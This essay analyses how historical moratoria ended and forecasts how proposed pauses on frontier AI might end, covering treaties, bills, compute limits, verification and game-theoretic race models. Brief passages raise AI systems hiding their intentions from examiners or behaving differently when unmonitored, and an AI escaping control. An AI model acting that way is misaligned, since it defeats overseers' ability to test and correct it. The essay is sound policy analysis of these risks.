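Two conservative senators, Orrin Hatch and Strom Thurmond, probably supported research partly for personal reasons. Their support fits Kingdon's view, quoted by DeLeo and colleagues, that a policymaker's "personal experience" can work like a focusing event. But neither senator changed when a moratorium ended, because both President Bushes vetoed the bills that patients had campaigned for.

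Testimony may have mattered more for how long a moratorium stayed lifted, because conservatives like Thurmond helped give the 1993 law on fetal tissue a broad majority.

Opponents can use the same tactic, as families who had adopted frozen embryos did in Congress. Psychologists have also become more doubtful about the idea behind it. Early experiments suggested that people give more to one named victim than to a group, but several large replications have found little or no effect. Because these studies looked at donations, they are only weak evidence about how legislators vote.

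Testimony is probably the most overrated of the proposed causes, because hearings are public and memorable. It usually helps supporters who already have the votes, or gives a wavering politician a reason to change sides.

### Institutional drift

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, developed the idea of drift to explain why American social programmes protected people less over time although Congress rarely cut them. Family life and work had changed, and opponents of the programmes only had to block updates. His definition is narrower than the one used here, because it covers only cases where circumstances change around a fixed rule. When officials or companies use the same rule for a different purpose, he calls it conversion, following the political scientist Kathleen Thelen.

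He expects the form of change to depend on how hard it is to pass a new law and how much freedom the existing rule leaves to the people applying it.

| Form of change | When Hacker expects it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | New laws are hard to pass and the rule leaves little freedom | EU rules on GM crops came to cover gene-edited plants, which did not exist when legislators wrote them |
| Conversion | New laws are hard to pass but the rule leaves a lot of freedom | The ethics board created to protect fetal tissue research blocked it in 2020 |
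| Layering (adding a new rule beside the old one) | New laws are possible but the old rule resists change | The EU's 2026 law on edited plants left most GM rules in place |
| Revision or repeal | Both are easy | NIH ended the gain-of-function pause with a notice |

The theory fits these examples fairly well. Belgium repealed its phase-out even though its coalition governments give several parties a chance to block change, but the Greens, the party most likely to object, had just left office. This is consistent with Hacker's account, in which the difficulty of change depends on both how many parties have a veto and how far apart they are.

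Drift explains the long decline of the NIH committee on recombinant DNA better than any other cause. Google and Anthropic had also changed how they applied their commitments before Google dropped its pledge and Anthropic rewrote its promise. But drift sometimes tightens the rules instead, as it did when the American ethics board lapsed in 1980 and when the EU's old definition covered gene-edited crops. It is an underlying cause and almost never a trigger, because it doesn't happen on a particular date.

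Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, found that when drift hurts people, established groups adapt and new ones form, and both tend to look for workarounds because the original rule is still in place. These workarounds are usually second best and create problems of their own. Supporters of gene editing similarly sought a separate category for their plants instead of a repeal of the GM rules. That left growers of older GM crops no better off.

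### Expiry dates

A moratorium with an expiry date, often called a sunset clause, ends unless somebody renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, explains that such a law differs from a permanent one only in this way. He traces the argument for expiry dates to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the two-year limit on army funding in the US Constitution. Hamilton thought that regular votes would force legislators to reconsider and give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

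Gersen favours wider use of temporary laws for newly recognised risks, though he admits that legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than a new law. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical. She argues that expiry dates increase the influence of interest groups, make planning harder, and do not tend to give lawmakers better information.

The cases give both some support. Switzerland's nuclear moratorium expired after ten years, but parliament has renewed the country's GM moratorium five times. The US Congress has renewed its ban on funding embryo destruction in every annual health budget since 1996. *Temporary Legislation* describes a similar contrast in the United States, where Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004 but renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, in 2006.

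*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that whether legislators renew a temporary law depends on the permanent policy that would apply without it, and on whether key legislators can accept that policy. When Switzerland's nuclear moratorium expired, the country went back to licensing rules under which it already ran reactors. If the GM moratorium had expired, companies could have applied to sell seed before there were rules to keep GM and ordinary fields apart. An expiry date allows a moratorium to end without majority support for ending it, but it works best when the rules that will follow are ready.

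### Competition between rivals

The Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in 1961 and 1987 is the best evidence that competition ends moratoria. In 1961 the Soviet Union was behind in weapons design, and in 1987 the United States was still testing. But tests by other countries often didn't end a moratorium. France kept its moratorium while China tested, and the United States kept its own through tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. A rival's tests seem to lead a country to resume testing when it fears falling behind or sees no benefit in stopping alone. The country in the lead has more reason to keep the moratorium.

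Competition is also a convenient excuse. In 1961 the Soviet Union could cite French tests that had begun eighteen months earlier, and Google cited global competition when it had already been returning to military work for years. Anthropic's case is harder to classify, because it cited competitors when it weakened its promise but later delayed a training run while they continued. Competition is probably a real cause in the company cases, though the companies had reason to emphasise it.

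### The limits of comparing a few cases

The most serious objection to these verdicts is that the cases are few and most were included because something changed. A cause that appears before every ending might also appear before many years in which nothing changed. The studies of federal programmes and repeals avoid this problem by also counting policies that survived, but they cover only the United States, and mostly spending programmes or ordinary laws. Maas points out in his Verfassungsblog essay that people also remember failures of arms control more readily than weapons that nobody built. Someone who relied on the famous cases would probably overestimate how often stops end.

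The causes also overlap. Kenya had both a drought and a new president in 2022, so their effects are hard to separate. Some comparisons help. Kenya's previous president had faced droughts without lifting the ban. Belgium's gas shock was enough to save two reactors while the Greens were in office, but repeal came only after they left. Switzerland ended one moratorium and renewed another under the same constitution and with much the same electorate. Other things differed in each comparison too, so none is a controlled experiment.

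*Efficacy of AI Activism* measures a cause's influence by comparing the probability of an outcome with and without it. With Clinton as president, the fetal tissue moratorium was almost certain to end in 1993. If Bush had won, the chance would have been perhaps one in four, since supporters had fallen 14 votes short of overriding his veto. By this measure, the election's influence was about 70 percentage points, while the influence of the patients' testimony on when the moratorium ended was perhaps 5 points. These are rough guesses, and someone who thought patients had decided the 1992 election would give them far more credit.

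### Why some endings lasted

The three endings that collapsed within six months, in Kenya, England and France, were all decisions by leaders who had just taken office. The French one was short partly by design, since Chirac had announced a limited series of tests. Kenya's president had not consulted the public, and Truss lacked the support of her own MPs. Clinton and Obama acted just as quickly, but majorities in Congress already supported their decisions. Congress also put Clinton's fetal tissue decision into law within five months.

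A moratorium's legal form matters because later administrations can easily change a president's executive orders (Thrower 2017, *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*). For example, officials lifted the pause on gain-of-function research by notice, and the next Trump administration could restore it without asking Congress.

Several endings lasted because the rules that replaced the moratorium gave its supporters some of what they wanted. NIH set containment levels, the EU required labels, and OpenAI added privacy forms. The 2017 framework for gain-of-function research was supposed to do the same, but officials rarely used it and kept their reasons secret, so few critics had any reason to defend it after the pandemic.

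Hacker argues that policies last longer when they create large organisations with high start-up costs, benefit organised groups, or encourage people to make long-term plans. The same seems true of decisions to end a moratorium. After 1975, laboratories and then companies built their work around recombinant DNA, and European farmers came to depend on imported GM feed. In England, by contrast, nobody had fracked a well when the moratorium returned five weeks after it was lifted, and Italy had no working reactors when the Fukushima accident ended the country's first attempt to return to nuclear power.

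The same process can strengthen a stop. Swiss farmers sell their produce as "GM-free", and German power companies spent a decade planning to close their reactors. But age alone does not protect a ban. Parliaments ended the Belgian and Swedish phase-outs after more than twenty years, perhaps because few organised groups made money from keeping reactors closed.

A disaster can reverse the end of a moratorium even when that end has a firm basis in law. After Fukushima, Germany reversed the extension of reactor lifetimes that its parliament had approved a few months earlier. Sweden's decision to allow replacement reactors, passed in 2010 by two votes, survived the same accident. The decision committed nobody to build anything, so there was no project to cancel, and Sweden's existing reactors still supplied much of the country's electricity.

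## What proposals for an AI pause say about ending it

People who want to pause AI have to decide what should end the pause, as the sponsors of older moratoria did. The main proposals range from a pause of two or three months to one that could last decades.

The oldest proposal is an open letter from March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems. In October 2025 the institute issued a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

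Three more proposals followed in 2026. In July, employees of AI companies released the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and in November Amodei proposed a waiting period for new models. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a "Plan A" for an international slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants governments to pause first and then negotiate a deal like Plan A.

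| Proposal | Who would decide to end it | What would have to be true | Expiry date | If somebody refuses or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Companies and outside experts | Shared safety rules in place | None (minimum of six months) | Governments impose a moratorium |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Nobody named | Scientific consensus on safety, strong public support | None | Not covered |
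| Draft treaty, 2025 | United States and China together | Danger has passed | None (review every three years) | A year's notice, then loss of its AI chips |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | – | No pause proposed, only tools for one | – | – |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | New federal department | Rules and review process in place | None given | Prison for violators |
| Amodei's waiting period, 2026 | Set by law, though an agency could lengthen it | Time has passed | 60 to 90 days per model | Other countries not bound |
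| Plan A | Governments, by agreement | High confidence in how to build AI safely | None given | If talks fail, slow resumption |

### Conditions about safety

The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Companies and independent experts were supposed to use the time to write rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". None of the leading laboratories paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the risks of later models from the weak ones available then. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

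The 2025 statement sets no minimum term for its ban, which would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Signatories have described the statement differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, presented it as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Both readings are possible because nobody has said who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

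Public support, the second condition, might take longer to secure than scientific agreement. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. This suggests that scientific agreement would win over many people. But in Europe, research showing that GM crops were no riskier than other crops did little to make them popular.

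Scher and colleagues give the most detailed conditions. They suggest that governments might lift restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the technology. World leaders could add other requirements, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

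None of these conditions is binding. The draft treaty has unlimited duration and leaves changes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could raise the limits on AI training only if both agreed, so either government alone could keep the restrictions in place. A review conference would meet every three years, but the treaty would continue if the conference reached no agreement. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops, by contrast, expires unless parliament renews it, as parliament always has.

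The treaty could still loosen gradually. Its technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as training models for self-driving cars or medicine, unless the United States or China objected. It could also propose higher limits. The body's director could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

### Conditions about rules and dates

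Two bills in the US Congress set conditions for ending a pause that officials or legislators could meet without settling any scientific question. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a separate pause on other advanced AI. The pause would end when a new federal agency was running and had written rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that companies would then need federal approval before releasing an advanced system.

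This resembles the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, which officials lifted after finishing a review framework. It shares a weakness with the 1975 rule on embryo research, which became a ban when its ethics board lapsed. A president or Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by not staffing the new agency.

Much would also depend on which systems fell under the pause and which under the permanent ban. The sponsors' definition of superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. That is much wider than the Future of Life Institute's definition, which requires a system to outperform all humans. Some of the models that companies were waiting to develop might therefore be permanently banned.

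Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto the bill.

In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The moratorium would therefore end only if Congress acted again. Legislators who wanted new data centres would have a reason to pass a safety law, while those who opposed data centres for other reasons, such as electricity prices, would have a reason to delay one.

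Amodei's waiting period is the only proposal with a fixed end. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, but could use it for other purposes in the meantime. The wait would end whether or not anyone had learned more about the model's safety. An agency could extend it substantially, so its length would partly depend on who ran the agency.

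Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so its similar result is not independent support. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the policy to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

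Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model that lacks safeguards. The block would end when the safeguards caught up, and other companies could carry on in the meantime. Parekh reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar on the same day. They want shared limits on how capable AI may become, which would rise as developers proved their safeguards, but they did not say who would enforce the limits. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September.

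### Verification and withdrawal

A country is unlikely to stay in a pause for long if it suspects a rival is cheating. Scher and colleagues would check compliance mainly by tracking computer chips, because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive ones and few companies make them. They would rather restrict dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

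Their draft treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The ban would already have covered some models available in 2025, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered building open to inspectors.

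The reason for choosing 16 chips is that an unregistered cluster of that size would be too slow to break the ban easily. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so the time they need is:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

A run of 10^24 operations would take a hundred times as long, or about two years.

But better training methods would make the limit less effective every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep models at the same level, the limit would have to fall too:

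limit after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10^22, close to the level below which the treaty requires no monitoring. The treaty therefore also bans research into better training methods. Its designers call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but without it a long pause would have to become stricter over time to have the same effect. The ban would also be much harder to check than a limit on chips, since a few researchers can work on an idea without a data centre.

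Members could request inspections of suspicious sites, up to twenty a year in any one country. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a total ban on nuclear tests, although their proposals differed by only a few inspections a year. Twenty is generous by comparison, but the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The two governments would also rely on their intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

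Amodei prefers to start by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access to AI companies as employees, as bank supervisors have in some countries, so that they can check how a company trains its models. This would probably reveal more about a cooperative company than counting its chips. It would not reveal a secret government project, which a rival would worry about most.

Under the draft treaty, a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could impose sanctions, sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. The commentary on the draft acknowledges that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The penalties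 would be hardest to impose on the United States and China, whose withdrawal would matter most.

### Would a temporary pause become permanent?

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would go on indefinitely even if its supporters meant it to be short. A sufficiently capable AI might hide its intentions even from people examining it closely, so no available test could prove that a new system was safe. If ending the pause required proof of safety, nobody could provide it in six months, and perhaps not in decades. Politicians would extend the pause each time it was due to end, with support from people who had other reasons to want it, such as fear of losing their jobs. A growing hardware overhang would also make restarting seem more dangerous.

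This is a serious objection to the 2023 letter's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt. It applies a little less to the 2025 statement, because scientists can reach a consensus without proof. It applies much less to the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, which could end once officials had done their work. But rules written by a new agency would not show that advanced AI was safe, so the people most worried about extinction would have little reason to consider them sufficient.

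Supporters of a long halt partly accept the objection. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose might last decades. They think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but might also be too short. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they think governments should prepare for a long pause. They also warn that leaders might eventually have to choose between ending the agreement and letting a secret project build superintelligence first.

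Another reply is that governments could lift a pause in stages. They could raise the limit on training a little, study the resulting models and then decide whether to raise it again. This would require proof only that the next step was safe, not that superintelligence was. NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA in stages. But each step with AI would require a judgement about risk, and Lifland, who favours a pause, admits that the science of risk assessment cannot yet settle disputes about that risk.

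Lifting a pause in stages would also depend on what researchers could do during it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the most extreme proposals focus on banning AI development and neglect safety research and the approval of safe projects. A strict limit on training would leave researchers studying weaker models than those that worry them, an objection Amodei made to the 2023 letter. A looser limit would allow better research but also more dangerous models.

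### The case against a general pause

Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, even though he signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wants companies to slow down. Part of his reason is that a delay could postpone medical cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients and their families made much the same argument to Congress about fetal tissue. The argument is stronger against a halt of several decades than against one of six months.

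His other main concern is China. Scher and colleagues agree with him that an American pause would accomplish little on its own, since they estimate that Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. They disagree with him about whether a joint pause is possible.

Carlsmith thinks that people often exaggerate the incentive to race. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, it makes sense to race too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. To see when going slowly is better, suppose that extinction is worth 0, a world led by your country 1 and a world led by the rival some lower value r, and that going slowly leads to a world halfway between the two:

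value of going slowly = 0.9 × (1 + r) ÷ 2

value of racing = 0.5

Going slowly is better whenever r is more than about 0.11. A country would therefore have reason to keep to a pause unless it thought a world led by its rival was almost as bad as extinction. This assumes both governments believe the risks are roughly this high. A government that thought the chance of extinction was tiny would race anyway. Carlsmith also worries that an international agreement could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or give an advantage to authoritarian governments.

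Lifland would test China's willingness by pausing AI research and development first, as soon as possible, and then trying hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind, while trying to slow China down. His pause could therefore end before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely.

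## How a pause on frontier AI would probably end

Lifland would end a pause if talks with China failed. How a pause ended would probably depend most on whether China took part, so this section gives separate forecasts for a pause with China and one without it.

A domestic or voluntary pause would be an American law, or a pledge among American companies, that stopped the training of general-purpose models more capable than the best existing ones. Chinese developers could continue. A verified agreement would bind both the United States and China and let inspectors check compliance. Both forecasts start from the day a pause begins and do not estimate how likely one is. A pause counts as over once developers openly train more capable models again, even if no one has repealed it.

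A domestic pause would have about an even chance of ending within a year and a four-in-five chance of ending within three. A verified agreement would have about an even chance of lasting five years. Half of the 22 earlier stops ended within three and a half years, but the group includes only stops that ended, so that figure is probably too low for an agreement that two governments worked hard to negotiate.

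| Main reason for the ending | Domestic or voluntary pause | Verified US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A rival resumes, or leaders suspect it has | 45% | 35% |
| Exemptions grow until the pause restrains nobody | 10% | 15% |
| Officials or companies accept a safety method as sufficient | 20% | 15% |
| Economic losses build a coalition against the pause | 10% | 12% |
| Patients persuade leaders that delay costs lives | 1% | 1% |
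| An expiry date passes without renewal | 12% | 4% |
| None (still in force after ten years) | 2% | 18% |

These percentages are rough judgements, and a five-point gap between two of them means little. An election would often determine when a pause ended, as in many of the earlier cases. The table lists such endings under the pressure the new government was responding to.

### A rival resumes, or seems to

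The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 because it was behind, whereas in a domestic American AI pause, the leading country would be the one that had stopped. Chinese companies would keep training while American companies waited, and by Amodei's estimate the usual American lead would be gone within six to twelve months. Officials would then argue that the pause was only helping China, and the companies would ask to restart. For this reason, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls a pause by the leading developer self-limiting. He adds that a competitor persuaded by the case for caution might stop too, which would make the pause last longer.

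How quickly the lead disappears depends on how much the pause slows the companies down. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research would have more effect, because companies would repeat it with every model. If they kept it up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, compared with about two months for Amodei's longer wait. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. All these figures are midpoints of wide ranges from a single group's model.

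A mild pause could last a long time because it would give rivals almost no advantage. A pause that also stopped research would allow much more time for safety work but would put the country that adopted it at a greater disadvantage. So a pause by one country would probably either do little or end soon.

A verified agreement is meant to remove this problem. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when two states would keep to one out of self-interest. In their model, each state either races or pauses, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They chose that figure partly because, in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The best choice for each state depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how sure both are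 that anyone can build superintelligence, and how costly it would be to lose control of it. Four situations can result:

- **Safe harmony:** both states pause, because losing control would cost more than winning could bring.
- **Trust:** both prefer a joint pause, but each would race if it expected the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.
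- **Preemption:** both race, although both know that it could end in disaster.

Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level. The model also suggests that states race more readily when they are confident they can build superintelligence. An agreement signed before anyone knew how to build it could therefore weaken as researchers worked out the method, even if neither side cheated.

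Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence comes mostly from open letters and polls, which are weak evidence of how heads of government weigh the risk. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten American voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump nevertheless opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Whether a pause lasted would depend more on leaders' suspicion of a rival than on the public's.

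AI differs from nuclear testing in ways that mostly make this route more likely. Training happens inside buildings, so it is harder to detect than an atmospheric test, which aircraft could pick up from far away. A rival could also catch up without any training by stealing a model's weights. And because AI helps with AI research, a secret project that got slightly ahead might keep extending its lead. But a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the country that built it, whereas a Soviet test did not endanger the Soviet Union much. A government that believed this might hold back even after a rival resumed.

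During a domestic pause, the sign to watch for would be a Chinese model that came within about three months of the best American one on independent tests. Under an agreement, the signs would be a refused inspection or a government accusation without published evidence, like Washington's over China's alleged nuclear test. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If the two governments used it to settle a suspicion privately, an agreement would look considerably safer.

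### Exemptions for medicine, defence and safety research

NIH exempted almost half of the projects that the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research had halted. A pause on AI would probably need exemptions to begin, because lawmakers would not want to block medical research, defence officials would not want to fall behind, and safety researchers would need capable models to study. Each exemption would be reasonable on its own, but together they could allow most of the work that the pause was meant to stop.

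The gain-of-function exemptions covered particular projects on flu and MERS, but AI models are much more general. A developer that trained a very capable model to design drugs might find that it was also good at writing software, and could copy it for other uses at almost no cost. Far more money would also be at stake, so companies would have a strong reason to describe ordinary projects as medical or safety work. Even without exemptions, a pause that covered only pretraining would let developers keep improving their existing models in the later stages of training.

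Bostrom warns that a national security exemption could push AI work from civilian companies into the military, where it would be less open and safety research might be less competent. This exemption is the most likely to undo a verified agreement, because each government would want one and neither would readily let the other's inspectors into its military sites. In the table, exemptions have a larger share for an agreement than for a domestic pause, mainly because they would have more years to accumulate under an agreement.

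A government could show how far exemptions had weakened a pause by publishing how much computing power exempt projects used. Once they used more in a year than the largest training run before the pause had used, the pause would be mostly over in practice. If officials classified the figure, outsiders should assume it was growing.

### A safety method that officials accept

At Asilomar in 1975, scientists agreed to resume most experiments because they expected weakened bacteria to contain the danger. They could later test this by counting how many of the bacteria survived outside the laboratory. An AI developer would have to show that a more capable model would behave well in untested situations, including ones where it could detect that it was not being monitored.

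One of Bostrom's models shows how little a series of successful tests might prove. He assumes that a system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose that two systems have risks of 10% and 20%, and that their risks stay the same throughout five tests:

chance that the 10% system passes all five = 0.9^5 ≈ 59%

chance that the 20% system passes all five = 0.8^5 ≈ 33%

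The safer system would therefore be less than twice as likely as the riskier one to pass all five tests. A system with an 80% risk would pass all five only about three times in 10,000. Such tests could rule out a very dangerous system but could not show that a system was safe enough.

People could still accept a safety method long before the evidence showed whether it worked. In a voluntary pause, the companies themselves would decide whether to accept it, as the flu researchers did in 2013, which is why this route has a 20% share for a domestic pause. Under a verified agreement, two governments would have to accept the same method. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, while Amodei thinks the right choices could do so without a pause. A government that accepted a method within the first year or two would more likely be approving a procedure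 than responding to a discovery.

AI systems would probably do much of the safety research during a pause, which complicates this route. They could produce a good method sooner, but people would have to judge evidence that came partly from the kind of systems they were worried about. A useful early sign would be a pass mark published before testing began. A standard that a developer announced only after meeting it would be much weaker evidence.

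### Economic losses and public opinion

Higher energy prices helped end bans on nuclear power because voters could see the increases on their bills. The downside of a pause on training would be less obvious, because people could keep using existing models.

The losses would be very large, but they would fall mainly on a small number of companies and their investors. In March 2026 Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were planning to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Companies would lobby against a general pause from the first day. The closest equivalent of the 2022 gas shock would be a fall in share prices that hurt people's pensions, or a recession that politicians could plausibly blame on the pause. Either would win the companies wider support.

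The public would initially support a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in a summer 2025 poll, 67% of Americans favoured a temporary pause on AI that could outperform people at most tasks, and 16% opposed it. The question described the pause as lasting until stronger regulations were in place, which probably increased support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards.

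Poll results differ on how these views vary with age. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were less likely than older people to think AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* gives the figure for people aged 65 or over). A Fox News poll of voters showed a similar gap on regulation. But younger people were at least as worried as older ones in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* and in the survey figures on jobs in Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026).

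| Source (2026) | View | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Tech Newsday | AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% |
| Fox News | Regulating AI is urgent | 69% | 84% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% | 70% |
| Axios | AI will take away jobs over the next 20 years | 73% | 63% |

Ortutay and Sanders reported that by late September, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people aged 60 or over. Some of the change since May may be real. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, the largest rise of any age group. But the polls asked different questions, and some interviewed few young people. Annenberg's figure for adults under 30 rests on 213 interviews, so its margin of error is at least six points.

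Generational turnover is unlikely to end a pause. Even if support for a pause differed by 20 points between the people joining and leaving the electorate, national opinion would shift by less than half a point a year. A recession or an accident could shift it much more in a month.

Worries about jobs would also weaken a coalition against the pause, because many workers might see a pause as protection. In another poll, reported by Axios, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. In September, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). If the Republican share fell well below half, opposing the pause could become a party position, and the next change of government could end the pause.

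### Patients and the cost of waiting

Patients asked Congress to end the moratorium on fetal tissue transplants, but the timing of its end depended on an election. Patients could make a broader argument against an AI pause, because supporters of AI expect it to help with almost every disease. By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day. If AI could eventually prevent most of those deaths, even a short delay might lead to millions more deaths.

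Bostrom develops this argument by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he thinks, its medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone would then increase average life expectancy if:

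(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

This compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting, which gives researchers time to reduce the risk while people continue to die of other causes. In his simplest model, the best delay in years is:

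t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose p is 50% and research cuts the risk by a fifth each year, so r is about 0.22. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, the best delay is about seven years. It is about two years for someone with ten years left and about nine for someone with sixty. Bostrom points out that old and sick people should therefore want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones.

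His more elaborate models, which allow for the fact that people value distant years less and dislike gambling with their lives, usually favour delays of months or a few years. He thinks developers should move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and then pause briefly before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers could study the actual system. By this reasoning, a pause now might delay cures without making the eventual launch much safer.

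Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction. Häggström, who at 58 should be receptive to the argument, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in *Full speed ahead* and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it as a case for speeding up, although Bostrom says it supports no particular policy.

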